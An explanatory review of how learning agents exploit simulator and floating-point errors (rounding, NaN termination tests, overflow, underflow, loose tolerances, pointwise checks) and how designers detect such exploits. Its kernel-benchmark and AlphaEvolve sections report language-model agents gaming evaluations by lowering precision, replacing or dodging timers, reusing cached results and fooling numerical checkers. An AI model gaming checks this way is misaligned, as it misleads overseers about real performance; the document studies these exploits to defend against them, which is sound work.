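The policy with four unscaled clusters succeeded in every attempt, although the paper's abstract says that the method "critically enables" training for this task. The scaled version was faster and failed once, but one failure is too small a difference in 20 attempts to show that either is more reliable. The results do support the weaker conclusion that poor contact handling can prevent a policy from learning.

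The policy trained with two clusters looks most like an exploit. It succeeded in simulation but could only push the real pins partway in. Vuong and Pham think the pins usually touch the hole at four points, so two clusters gave the policy misleading forces. The policy may have earned reward because two contacts made the simulated insertion easier, or it may have learned a sound strategy that relied on force readings the real sensor never produced. Running the same policy in simulation with ten scaled clusters would have helped distinguish these explanations, but Vuong and Pham do not report such a test.

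Their study varied the number and stiffness of contacts, not the solver's iterations or tolerance. Le Lidec and colleagues examined solver accuracy but didn't train a policy. Wong and colleagues write that researchers still don't systematically understand how contact solvers and integration settings affect learning. Their clearest example of agents exploiting contact is the wall sliding in Habitat, which isn't caused by a solver stopping before it converges.

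Researchers could test for an exploit directly by training policies for the same task with, say, 4, 20 and 100 solver iterations, then running each policy at the other two settings. If the policies trained with 4 iterations lost reward at 100 while the others kept theirs, that would be good evidence of an exploit. A task in which a heavy arm handles light objects would suit this test, because the error from stopping the solver early is largest there and the policy controls when the load changes.

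## When can limited number precision be turned into reward?

The integrator and the contact solver would make errors even on a computer that stored every number exactly. Real computers keep a limited number of digits, which adds rounding errors. These are negligible in most robot simulations, but they become serious far from the origin, near the ends of the number range and in calculations that have no valid answer. They also affect environments that reward programs or mathematical objects, because the checker must accept small differences, which an agent can exploit.

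### Gaps between neighbouring numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number uses 1 bit for its sign, 8 for an exponent k and 23 for a fraction f. Its value is ±1.f × 2ᵏ, with the fraction written in binary. About 8.4 million evenly spaced numbers lie between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹, so the gap between neighbours is 2ᵏ⁻²³ and doubles at every power of two.

A simulator that stores positions in metres therefore places bodies less precisely the further they are from the origin. If a body moves less than half the gap between adjacent representable positions in one timestep, its new position rounds back to the old one. The table shows the speed below which this happens with a timestep of 1 millisecond.

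| Distance from the origin | Gap between positions | Slowest speed that moves a body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.00012 mm | 0.06 mm/s |
| 100 m | 0.0076 mm | 3.8 mm/s |
| 10,000 m | 0.98 mm | 0.49 m/s |
| 1,000,000 m | 62.5 mm | 31 m/s |

At 10,000 metres, a body with a velocity of 0.4 metres per second should advance 0.4 millimetres per timestep. That is less than half the 0.98-millimetre gap between representable positions, so the body never moves. At 0.5 metres per second, each step rounds up to a whole gap, and the body travels at 0.98 metres per second.

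A policy could gain from either error. If the reward is based on distance, holding a speed of 0.5 metres per second earns almost twice as much as it should. A policy can also earn reward for walking when the body isn't moving, if the reward uses the stored velocity and that velocity is 0.4 metres per second.

A shorter timestep makes this artifact worse, as it did with the rounded velocities in *Quake III*. With a 5-millisecond timestep, the body at 0.4 metres per second would advance two gaps per step and travel at 0.39 metres per second, close to the correct speed. The useful refinement test is therefore to switch to 64-bit numbers, whose gap at 10,000 metres is about two trillionths of a metre, rather than shorten the timestep.

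Few robots get that far from the origin. At 1 metre per second, a robot covers 20 metres in a 20-second episode and would need almost three hours to reach 10,000 metres. Training many robots in one shared world increases the distances somewhat. If 4,096 robots start on a square grid 5 metres apart, with the origin at one corner, the largest coordinate is 315 metres. With a 5-millisecond timestep, only bodies slower than about 3 millimetres per second would fail to move there, which is too slow to matter much for walking. The error is more likely to matter in simulations of aircraft, spacecraft or long drives.

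### Overflow, underflow and NaN

When a result exceeds the largest 32-bit number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, standard arithmetic *overflows* and returns infinity. The smallest positive number with full precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Standard arithmetic stores numbers closer to zero less precisely, as *subnormal* numbers, but some programs turn these off to save time. Results that small then *underflow* to zero.

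Calculations with no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero or infinity minus infinity, return *NaN*, short for "not a number". Any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN, so a single NaN contact force can spread to a body's velocity, then to its position, and then to everything the body touches.

NaN also affects tests, because checking whether it is less than, greater than or equal to any number gives false. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 per decision for up to 500 decisions, but ends the episode early if the robot's height is below 0.2 metres. A robot that falls after 100 decisions earns 100. If the fall turns its height into NaN, this test is false from then on, so the episode runs to its full length and the robot earns 500. The opposite test, which continues the episode only while the height is at least 0.2, would end it at once.

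The robot gets those extra 400 points only if the reward is still a number. In most environments, some reward terms depend on speeds or forces, so a NaN in any of these makes the whole sum NaN. A policy gradient update then usually turns the network's weights into NaN as well, and training fails. However, C's standard minimum function, fmin, ignores NaN and returns its other argument. A reward that uses fmin to cap the ratio of actual to commanded speed at 1 would give the full score to a robot whose speed is NaN.

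An evolutionary algorithm is more vulnerable to this exploit because it doesn't use gradients, which NaN would corrupt. Policy gradient methods would be vulnerable too if the environment replaced NaN with zero in the robot's observations, because training could continue. No published case seems to show a robot policy earning reward this way. NaN probably crashes training more often, as it did in runs from Frizza's cube-lifting experiments.

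### A braking force that rolled over to zero

Overflow produced reward in a 1997 experiment by Robert Feldt, which Lehman and colleagues recount. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

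Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When the hook caught the cable, some controllers produced a force too large for the program to store, and the number "rolled over" to zero. Zero force counted as no stress, so these controllers received a perfect score.

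The anecdote's title attributes the result to floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point arithmetic would have produced infinity, and presumably a terrible score. Integers with a fixed number of bits, however, roll over in many programs. An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, goes from 65,535 back to 0. Feldt's program may have converted the force to an integer at some point. The anecdote also doesn't explain how an aircraft with no braking force stopped. Perhaps the overflow affected only the first moment of contact, or only the stress calculation.

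More braking force increases the stress and lowers the score until the stored value overflows and the score becomes perfect. A search that took small steps from gentle braking would have moved away from the exploit, but an evolutionary search can jump to it. Feldt's search found the exploit quickly, which suggests that controllers that braked hard enough to cause the overflow were common and needed little tuning.

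Feldt's first-hand account includes neither the forces nor the number of controllers that caused an overflow. The experience led him to propose using evolution to test software, a proposal that Lehman and colleagues describe as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering.

Agents without a simulated body can reach very large numbers more easily. Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved neural network used an exponential function to choose its moves, so it could choose squares extremely far away. It could win without a numerical overflow, because its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include these squares, ran out of memory and forfeited.

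### Linear networks that used underflow

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) shows that a search can also exploit underflow. A linear layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, so ordinary networks put a nonlinear function between layers.

Underflow breaks this rule for very small numbers. If every number smaller in magnitude than m = 2⁻¹²⁶ becomes zero, the sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m depends on the order of addition. The exact sum is 1.9m. Adding the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes zero, and adding m then gives m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which also becomes zero, so the total is 2.5m, or 2.5 times the other result.

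Jakob Foerster and colleagues at OpenAI built a network with three linear layers to classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They divided the first layer's output by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the final output by the same factor. In exact arithmetic, the two steps would cancel. On the computer, the division moved the intermediate values into the range where underflow occurs, because most operations in their machine-learning library, TensorFlow, had subnormal numbers turned off.

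| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | over 99% | 96.7% |

Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, computes derivatives using rules of calculus that treat each operation as exact, so the derivatives don't reflect underflow. Evolution strategies instead make random changes to the weights and move towards the changes that score better. Underflow affects the scores, so this method could learn to use it. Training with evolution strategies more than halved the error rate on new images.

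As noted earlier, derivatives through a simulator include the program's errors. This is true of errors that are part of the formulas, such as those of a coarse integrator, but not of rounding. Derivatives therefore would not guide a search toward a rounding exploit, even one that a score-based search finds easily.

The experiment is weaker evidence about accidental exploits. The researchers deliberately put the network in the underflow range, and a robot's positions and forces are rarely near 10⁻³⁸. OpenAI also didn't report a run with subnormal numbers turned on, which would have directly tested whether the gain disappears. But a truly linear classifier gets only about 92% of new MNIST images right, so the improvement is hard to explain without underflow.

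### Lower precision within an error tolerance

Precision matters more directly when the reward depends on how fast a program runs. In several environments, the language model's task is to write faster *GPU kernels*, which are programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Calculations are often much faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit numbers, because the processor can do more operations at once and has less data to move.

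Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, present 235 such problems taken from real AI models. They score a kernel by comparing its running time T with a baseline time B and with L, an estimate of the shortest time the hardware allows:

S = 1 / (1 + (T − L)/(B − L))

If L is 50 microseconds and B is 100, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5. If switching to 16-bit arithmetic cuts its time to 60 microseconds, it scores 0.83. A kernel that gives wrong results scores zero, so the switch raises the score only if the correctness check accepts the kernel's output.

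That check cannot demand identical digits. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and a faster kernel usually changes the order. Checkers therefore compare each output y with a reference output r and commonly accept it if

|y − r| ≤ a + b|r|

where a is an absolute tolerance and b a relative one. Lin and colleagues use both, and also set the share of outputs that must match.

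A 16-bit number in the common FP16 format has about three significant decimal digits. It stores 0.1 as roughly 0.09998, an error of 0.024%. Converting that value back to 32 bits gives it the required format but does not restore the lost digits. A relative tolerance of 1% would accept the value, while one of 0.001% would reject it.

Long calculations can lose far more accuracy. If a program adds 1 repeatedly in FP16, the total stops at 2,048, because the next number FP16 can store is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. The body at 10,000 metres could not move for the same reason. An agent can avoid this error by multiplying in 16 bits and adding in 32, which keeps most of the extra speed and is more likely to stay within the tolerance.

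Lin and colleagues ran a system of AI agents on all their problems and flagged 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation. The most common method was to calculate in lower precision than the problem required and then convert the result back.

| Method | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Running work where the timer missed it | 100 | 2.5% |
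| Reusing stored results | 67 | 1.6% |

Lowering precision is sometimes legitimate. Of the 235 problems, 33 ask for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, and Lin and colleagues also allow lower precision elsewhere if the input and output formats match and the result meets tight tolerances. Engineers make the same choice in ordinary work when a model works well enough with fewer digits. Staying within the stated tolerance seems to make a reduction legitimate only if that tolerance reflects what the kernel's users need. If the designer picked a loose value for convenience, the agent earns reward for speed it gained by calculating less accurately.

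Lin and colleagues set most tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, measuring how much absolute tolerance it needed, and adding a 25% margin. They also reject unexpected infinite or NaN outputs. Otherwise, a checker that rejects a kernel only when "error above tolerance" is true would accept a kernel that returns nothing but NaN, for the same reason that the fallen robot's episode did not end.

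The 6.4% figure describes submissions by existing language models, whose weights stayed the same throughout. Training on the score could make lower precision much more common if the checker accepted it. Even without training, an undetected shortcut could have spread, because the agents worked in rounds and each new group could build on valid solutions from the previous one. The figure also leaves out undetected shortcuts and includes kernels that a tolerance check alone might have caught.

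### A wrong answer that passed the check in training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model with reinforcement learning to write faster kernels, using the measured speedup as the reward. Some of the model's programs stored their results under the memory address of the input. When a new input arrived at the same address, the program returned the old result instead of calculating a new one.

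The inputs had changed, so the old result should have been wrong, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass the error threshold. Li and colleagues don't say which tasks these were, but this could easily happen in a task whose output barely depends on the particular input. For example, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so a program that returns the average of an earlier set would pass a tolerance of 0.01 practically every time.

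Running more tests catches stored answers only for some programs. Li and colleagues required a kernel to match the reference on 1,000 random inputs because they considered the 5 inputs in earlier work too few. If a stored answer has a 90% chance of passing each test, it passes 5 tests 59% of the time but almost never passes 1,000. In the averaging example, a stored answer would pass all 1,000, so the designer would need a tighter tolerance or inputs with very different averages.

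The tolerance was a smaller weakness than the timer. In the initial training, 82 of 250 generated kernels (32.8%) moved work to a part of the processor that the timer did not monitor. This made the kernels appear 18 times faster overall.

### Constraints checked at separate points

Mathematical search adds another kind of approximation. A condition may have to hold at infinitely many points, while a program can test only some of them. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function

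f(x) = 0.001 − sin²(100πx)

equals 0.001 at every tested point, so it passes. Halfway between the points it drops to −0.999. A grid twice as fine would expose this function, but a new search against the finer grid could find another that dips between the new points.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report such behaviour in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. They tested it on 67 mathematical problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited weaknesses in the evaluation. In one example, the checker tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points instead of everywhere.

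Their most detailed case is the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function f that makes the smallest value of

∫ f(x)f(x + t) dx, for t between 0 and 1,

as large as possible relative to the square of the integral of |f|. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked. It "always eventually" produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

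Numerical integration estimates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. A narrow spike adds too much area if it falls on one of those points and none if it falls between them. A function could raise the ratio with spikes that count in the first integral but not in the second. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe the exact function, so this is only one way it might have worked.

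They would now restrict the search to step functions with a fixed step width and bounded height, which worked well on related problems. This closes the loophole because the integrals of a step function are finite sums. The first integral is also linear in t between multiples of the step width, so its minimum must occur at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. Checking this finite set of points therefore gives the exact minimum.

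Other problems in the paper required similar choices. Georgiev and colleagues compared two checkers for a problem about sign changes of functions: a fast floating-point checker, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used exact fractions. Another problem required a program to decide whether points lie exactly on lines, which rounding makes unreliable, so they used points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, although this excludes some valid arrangements. The checker for a third problem rejected any arrangement with points too close together or nearly in a line, so that rounding could not determine the result.

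A language model can also read the tolerance in the checker's code, whereas a robot policy has to find it by trial and error. In a problem about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that referred to the checker's tolerance by name. The program moved each block back by twice the tolerance to stay safely within the rules, but a program could also use the tolerance to break a rule by as much as the checker allows.

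### Verification in exact arithmetic

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used a fast approximate search but verified its result exactly. They proved that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is below 2.371177, improving on the previous bound of 2.371339. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the school method has an exponent of 3.

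The proof rests on an optimisation problem with nearly 7 million parameters. Earlier work had shown that any parameters that satisfy its constraints prove an upper bound Ω on the exponent. In this case the main constraint is

E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7

where E and M depend on the parameters. With such a small improvement at stake, a slight violation hidden by rounding could make the claimed bound false.

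The search used floating-point numbers on graphics processors. AlphaEvolve rewrote the optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours. A separate program then checked the final solution:

1. It rounded the parameters to exact fractions.
2. It did all further arithmetic with fractions, which introduces no rounding error.
3. It replaced each logarithm, which a fraction usually cannot express exactly, with a slightly larger or smaller fraction, whichever made the constraint harder to satisfy.

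For example, log₂ 7 (about 2.80735) is on the side that must not be larger, so the program has to round it up. If the constraint still holds with every logarithm rounded in the unfavourable direction, it holds for the true values.

Some quantities in E come from an iterative method that may stop early. Dupont and colleagues derive a limit on the remaining error and count that error against the solution. An unfinished calculation can therefore only weaken the bound they claim. In a physics simulator, by contrast, the error left by an unfinished contact solve can help the robot.

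Floating-point errors may still have influenced which versions of its optimisation program AlphaEvolve kept, but they cannot affect the proven bound. Running the exact check once at the end also takes much less computation than running it on every candidate. But a search can spend a long time on an exploit before the final check rejects it, as could have happened with the impossible integrals.

A tolerance can be as safe as exact arithmetic if a theorem supports it. AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound on how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Georgiev and colleagues accepted arrangements with a tiny total overlap, below about 10⁻²⁰, because a theorem guarantees that they can be adjusted into exact ones. For the problem of spreading points evenly over a sphere, they accepted errors up to 10⁻⁸ without such a guarantee, and they describe the results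 as high-precision candidates that still need a proof.

### How often each error is exploited

| Error | Best evidence | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded positions | Arithmetic only | No reported case in robot training |
| NaN in a termination test | Arithmetic only | No reported case of a policy gaining reward |
| Overflow | Feldt's aircraft, told by Lehman and colleagues | One experiment, no count |
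| Underflow | OpenAI's linear networks | One experiment, set up on purpose |
| Lower precision within a tolerance | Lin and colleagues | 259 submissions, 6.4% |
| Stored results within a tolerance | Li and colleagues on CUDA-L1 | "A few cases" |
| Checks or integrals at separate points | Georgiev and colleagues | "Always eventually" on one problem, no overall count |

These frequencies are not measured on a common scale, and only Lin and colleagues counted a numerical exploit systematically. Still, loose tolerances and checks at separate points have produced more documented exploits than rounding or overflow in a robot's physics. The tolerance applies every time the environment scores a program, but a walking robot would have to travel for hours before rounding mattered and could never reach the 10³⁸ metres needed for overflow. Language models have also learned from existing code that lower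 precision is faster, so they do not have to discover the shortcut by chance.

Even among agents that write kernels, numerical shortcuts are a minority of the exploits researchers found. Lower precision accounts for 44% of the submissions Lin and colleagues flagged, and most of the others interfered with the timer or reused earlier work. In CUDA-L1's initial training, the timing loophole was far more common than wrong results that fell within the error tolerance.

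## How can designers tell that a policy is using an artifact?

To find out how a policy earned a high return, designers can watch episodes, log extreme values, check the energy balance, rerun the policy with finer physics or in another simulator, and search for faults directly. Most of these checks need little computing time compared with training. They mainly require engineering work, which increases roughly in the order listed. The optimality-gap estimate of Muratore and colleagues cannot help, because all its simulated worlds share one solver.

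### Watching the best episodes

An engineer can sort episodes by return and watch the top few, since some exploits, such as a humanoid that flies, are obvious on screen. The engineer can also compare policies saved just before and just after a sudden rise in return, because a newly found exploit can cause one.

Brief errors are harder to see. Video at 30 frames per second captures only one of every six or seven 5-millisecond timesteps. The false contacts that Zhou and colleagues traced lasted a single physics step, so video showed a can flying out of a basket but not what had launched it. Rendering every timestep and playing the result slowly would help an engineer who knows which moment to look at.

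Viewers may also overlook small overlaps between objects when the robot completes its task. *Midas* (2022) compares Bullet with a simulator that prevents bodies from overlapping, on a peg-in-hole task. In many of the Bullet episodes counted as proper insertions, the peg visibly cut into the container. The overlap did not make the task easier to learn, since after the same amount of training, the policy trained in Bullet succeeded about 75% of the time and the policy trained in the other simulator succeeded over 90% of the time.

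Software can check more episodes than a person can, but it does not yet detect physics failures very reliably. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 1,000 short clips from games, half of which showed a physics failure. The best detector classified 69.2% correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Most of the faulty clips came from YouTube and Reddit, where someone had found them striking enough to post, so a subtle exploit would probably be harder to detect. That detector used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better.

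The question a designer asks a vision-language model also matters. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) asked four of these models to rate the gait of simulated humanoids from video. All four gave higher scores to jerkier motion, with an average correlation of 0.66 between score and jerkiness. A designer who asks such a model whether a gait looks good could therefore favour violent artifacts.

### Logging extremes

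Designers can log the deepest penetration, the largest contact force, the highest joint speed and the largest change of velocity in one timestep. The log has to cover every timestep. Environment code often reads the state only at the end of a control step, so it can miss an overlap that begins and ends before then.

Thresholds are easier to defend if they follow from physics. Gravity changes a falling object's velocity by about 0.04 metres per second in a 4-millisecond timestep. SimuGuard, the auditing tool that Zhou and colleagues built, looks for changes of at least 0.35 metres per second, about nine times as much. The object must also have just touched something, be moving faster than 0.5 metres per second, and travel at least 4 centimetres soon afterwards.

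SimuGuard then discards events with an ordinary explanation. If a can drops 10 centimetres, free fall alone gives it 1.4 metres per second, so the tool keeps the event only if the can exceeds 1.5 times that speed. It applies the same factor to objects carried by something the robot pushed, such as bread in a moving basket. These rules compare speeds rather than the work done on the object, so people still review the flagged clips.

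Examining only failed episodes can miss artifacts. Artifacts appeared in 59 of one policy's 260 episodes across five tasks that involved placing objects in containers, and 19 of those 59 episodes were successes. Most of the 19 came from the can task, where a can that flies out of the basket may land back in it. Monitoring for artifacts added 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing to each physics step, so it suits evaluation better than training.

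Contact force needs particular care because its peak depends on the timestep. If a 10-kilogram body drops 0.30 metres and stops within one 5-millisecond timestep, the average force over that timestep is about 4,900 newtons, or 50 times the body's weight. Averaged over 50 milliseconds, the force is about a tenth of that. Logging force multiplied by time avoids most of this problem.

Penetration depth is simpler to interpret, and *IndustReal* (2023) treats an assembly episode as suspect if the maximum depth exceeds 1 millimetre. But the log contains only what the engine reports, including any false contacts. Logs of extreme values also miss exploits that gain a little at every timestep, such as slow creep or a steady energy leak.

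### Auditing energy

Suppose a 10-kilogram robot starts at rest and raises its centre of mass by 0.30 metres. It gains 10 × 9.8 × 0.30 = 29.4 joules of potential energy. If its actuators supplied only 12 joules, the other 17.4 joules need an explanation.

A full audit calculates

unexplained energy = ΔK + ΔU + ΔS + D − W_motor − W_ext

and has to include the following terms:

- ΔK is the change in kinetic energy of every moving part, including rotation. A 10-kilogram robot that was already running at 1.9 metres per second had enough kinetic energy to account for the missing 17.4 joules.
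- ΔU is the change in gravitational potential energy of the robot and of any object it moves.
- ΔS is the change in energy stored in springs, soft bodies and compressed contacts.
- D is the energy lost to friction, damping and impacts.
- W_motor is the mechanical work of the motors, with braking counted as negative.
- W_ext is the work of outside forces, such as moving platforms or the random pushes that some training environments apply.

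An energy audit needs to count the work that motors absorb as negative. If the motors did 20 joules of work while pushing and absorbed 8 while braking, they supplied a net 12 joules. An audit that added the absolute values would record 28 joules, leaving only 1.4 joules unexplained instead of 17.4.

The kinetic energy of the motors' spinning parts is also easy to forget. Simulators often represent these parts by adding a *rotor inertia*, also called armature, to each joint. If each rotor inertia is 0.005 kilogram square metres and the joints turn at 20 radians per second, twelve motors hold 12 joules in total.

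The work must be calculated by multiplying each timestep's torque by the angle the joint actually moved. Estimating that angle from the speed at the start of the timestep gives too little work when a limb accelerates. Under semi-implicit Euler, a limb pushed from rest for four timesteps would appear to have gained a quarter of its kinetic energy without a source, although the simulation created no energy.

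Losses are often hard to measure, but they can only remove energy. If an engineer leaves out the losses, D, and the result is still well above zero, the simulation created at least that much energy. This shortcut works for a jump but not for a swimmer at constant speed, because the water removes energy as fast as the artifact supplies it and the robot's total energy barely changes. Checking Sims's twitching swimmers would therefore require measuring the drag.

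An engineer can also check the physics engine without a policy. Erez and colleagues let a simulated humanoid float without gravity or ground, so its momentum should stay constant. With joint limits, self-contacts and motors switched off too, its energy should also stay constant. Any drift is an error, but it may come from how the engine models physics rather than from its numerical methods. For example, the versions of PhysX and Havok they tested in 2015 ignored Coriolis forces, which arise when parts rotate.

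An energy audit cannot detect exploits that need no extra energy. For example, a foot that grips too well does no work while it stands still, and a small body that passes through a wall keeps its speed. Automatic energy checks do have some indirect support. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, an energy-like test from Zhang, Song and colleagues beat human judges on most measures, although the task was to find bugs in learning software.

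### Running a refinement test

For a robot with a 5-millisecond timestep and four timesteps per decision, a refinement test has five steps:

1. Halve the timestep twice, to 2.5 and then 1.25 milliseconds, and use 8 and then 16 timesteps per decision. The policy still acts 50 times a second.
2. Keep the motor model the same, including gains, torque limits and delays. A delay of two timesteps must become four and then eight.
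3. Adjust settings whose effect depends on the timestep, such as the share of an overlap that the engine corrects at each update.
4. Calculate the reward from values sampled at the same interval in all three versions.
5. Run the unchanged policy for several hundred episodes at each timestep, with different random seeds for the starting state and any noise, and compare the distributions of returns.

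With 300 episodes of 20 seconds each, the three versions need about 8.4 million physics updates, roughly 0.35% of the 2.4 billion in Pan and colleagues' training run.

The number of episodes determines how small a difference the test can detect. If returns vary with a standard deviation of 30, the difference between two averages of 300 episodes has a standard error of about 2.4. With 20 episodes in each average, the standard error is about 9.5, so a drop of 10 could easily be chance. Repeating the test on several independently trained policies also helps, because one training run may find an exploit that the others miss.

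Many timestep errors shrink in proportion to the timestep h. If a policy's return is R(h) = R₀ + ch, then 2R(h/2) − R(h) gives R₀, the return without the artifact. Halving the timestep a second time and measuring the return at h/4 shows whether the relationship is linear, which helps to identify the cause.

**Illustrative table: all returns are invented**

| Case | 5 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.25 ms | Likely reading |
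|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait that uses no artifact | 100 | 101 | 100 | The return does not depend on the timestep |
| Energy from the integrator | 140 | 120 | 110 | The gain halves each time, towards a return of 100 |
| False contacts | 140 | 139 | 141 | The timestep is the wrong setting to refine |
| Rounded velocity | 140 | 160 | 190 | A finer timestep makes the artifact stronger |
| Penalty that grows as h shrinks | 100 | 90 | 70 | Probably a false alarm from the reward |

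The test has to compare distributions because single trajectories diverge even when a policy exploits no artifact. A foot that lands slightly earlier changes the next contact force, which changes the next step. If small differences grow by a factor of about 150 per second, a difference of a ten-millionth of a metre reaches 10 centimetres in under 3 seconds. A policy that maintains balance will counteract some of this growth, but two runs can still end in different places with equally good returns.

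Erez and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they compared engines. They simulated each system with a timestep of 1/64 of a millisecond, then restarted coarser simulations from points along that reference path and compared only short pieces. An engineer could use this method to locate an exploit within an episode by finding the piece where coarse and fine physics disagree most. This is not always possible, because restoring a saved state can introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues found errors of millimetres to centimetres when they restored a state in PhysX after bodies had touched, so SimuGuard replays every episode from the start.

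SimuGuard can also replay the recorded motor commands with one physics setting changed, starting a tenth of a second before the first artifact. Everything before that moment is identical, which isolates the effect of the change. However, unlike in a fresh run, the policy cannot respond to what happens next.

A policy can do worse in a fresh run with corrected physics even if it didn't rely on the artifact. Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies, and one policy's success rate at placing objects in a basket fell from 87.5% to 50%. When they applied the limit only to the ejected object, for a fraction of a second around each artifact, the rate stayed at 87.5%. The permanent limit probably interfered with contacts that the task needed, so the drop is poor evidence of an exploit.

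A policy may also fail at a finer timestep only because its movements were tuned to the old one. Brief retraining helps distinguish this from reliance on an artifact. If the policy soon recovers its return without the artifact, it had a workable strategy that needed adjustment.

### When the measurement changes with the timestep

Shortening the timestep can change a reward term without changing the quality of the motion. Suppose an impact changes a joint's speed by 2 radians per second within one timestep. The measured acceleration is 400 radians per second squared with a 5-millisecond timestep and 800 with a 2.5-millisecond one. If the reward penalises the average squared acceleration over all timesteps, each such impact adds twice as much to the penalty after one halving of the timestep and four times as much after two. The last row of the table shows this pattern.

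Fu and colleagues ran into a related problem with a reward designed to make a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly. They measured smoothness by joint acceleration, which they calculated from successive joint positions. In their main training run in MuJoCo, the new reward cut this acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. In IsaacLab, with the same robot body and task, the reduction was only 2.2%, which could easily be due to chance.

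A follow-up test kept the same engine, MuJoCo, and changed the timestep. MuJoCo normally covers each 0.015-second interval in five substeps, which averages out brief contact spikes. With a single step of 1/60 of a second, joint acceleration was almost five times as high, although the policy made the same number of decisions per second. This is good evidence that neither this smoothness measure nor its reward weight is comparable across simulators with different timesteps.

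This result is weaker evidence about why the improvement disappeared. Three policies were retrained at the coarser timestep, so the figure combines a change in measurement with a change in gait. Running one fixed policy at both timesteps would separate the two. When the main MuJoCo comparison was repeated with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2% and not statistically significant, so much of the improvement that seemed to vanish in IsaacLab may have been luck in a single run.

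### Running the policy in another simulator

Sim-to-sim transfer can reveal artifacts that a smaller timestep doesn't remove, such as a faulty collision routine or a simplified friction law. It takes more work than changing the timestep because the engineer must rebuild the robot and the task in another engine. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) describes tools that make sim-to-sim transfer a standard step before deployment on two humanoid robots. The same observation and control code runs in the second simulator and on the robot, which removes one source of accidental differences.

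People often read too much into success in the second simulator. *GBC* (2025) describes a humanoid policy trained in Isaac Sim that also worked in MuJoCo, and concludes that it "is not overfitted to the Isaac Sim environment". This result makes it unlikely that the policy depended on an error found only in PhysX, Isaac Sim's physics engine. But the policy could still have used an error common to both engines, or used a PhysX error to gain extra return without needing that error to stay upright. Success in both simulators also provides little evidence of how closely simulated scores track real ones.

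Failure in another engine is even harder to interpret, because engines differ in many settings. *SKooP* (D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, where rotor inertia is zero by default. That value made the policy fail in MuJoCo. With a rotor inertia of 0.002 or 0.005 kilogram square metres, none of the reported tests ended in failure.

The policy worked in Isaac Gym with the two higher rotor inertia values as well as with the default of zero, so it did not depend on the zero. An engineer who had copied the default might still have concluded that the policy was exploiting Isaac Gym. D'Elia and colleagues do not explain the failure, but light joints with zero rotor inertia have very little resistance to acceleration, which can make stiff motor control unstable.

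The remaining difference was in turning speed, where the policy's squared error under standard conditions was about three times as high in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym (0.50 against 0.17). But the policy followed commands for forward and sideways speed slightly better in MuJoCo. The higher turning error could come from another mismatched parameter, a different friction model or an artifact. A refinement test in Isaac Gym would be a sensible next step.

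Some false alarms come from mistakes in the reward rather than the physics. Fu and colleagues moved their smoothness reward to the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, and at first kept a bonus for holding the torso above 1.1 metres. The G1's torso is only 0.793 metres high when it stands, so the robot never received the bonus and was penalised at every step. After they corrected the threshold, the bonus applied 94.1% of the time.

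*∇Mimic* (2026) shows how to trace such differences. It scores the same humanoid policies in two simulators with the same robot model and number of solver iterations. Early in training, policies scored up to about 0.01 better in the simulator they had trained in, and by the end the difference was at most 0.001. In contrast, switching on collisions between the robot's own limbs reduced another method's score from 0.87 to 0.75. Changing the collision shapes accounted for about 0.02, and using 10 solver iterations instead of 100 had no measurable effect.

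In that case, one setting accounted for nearly all of the drop. If limbs can pass through each other because the designer switched off their collisions, the simulator is solving the equations it was given, so the extra score comes from a modelling error.

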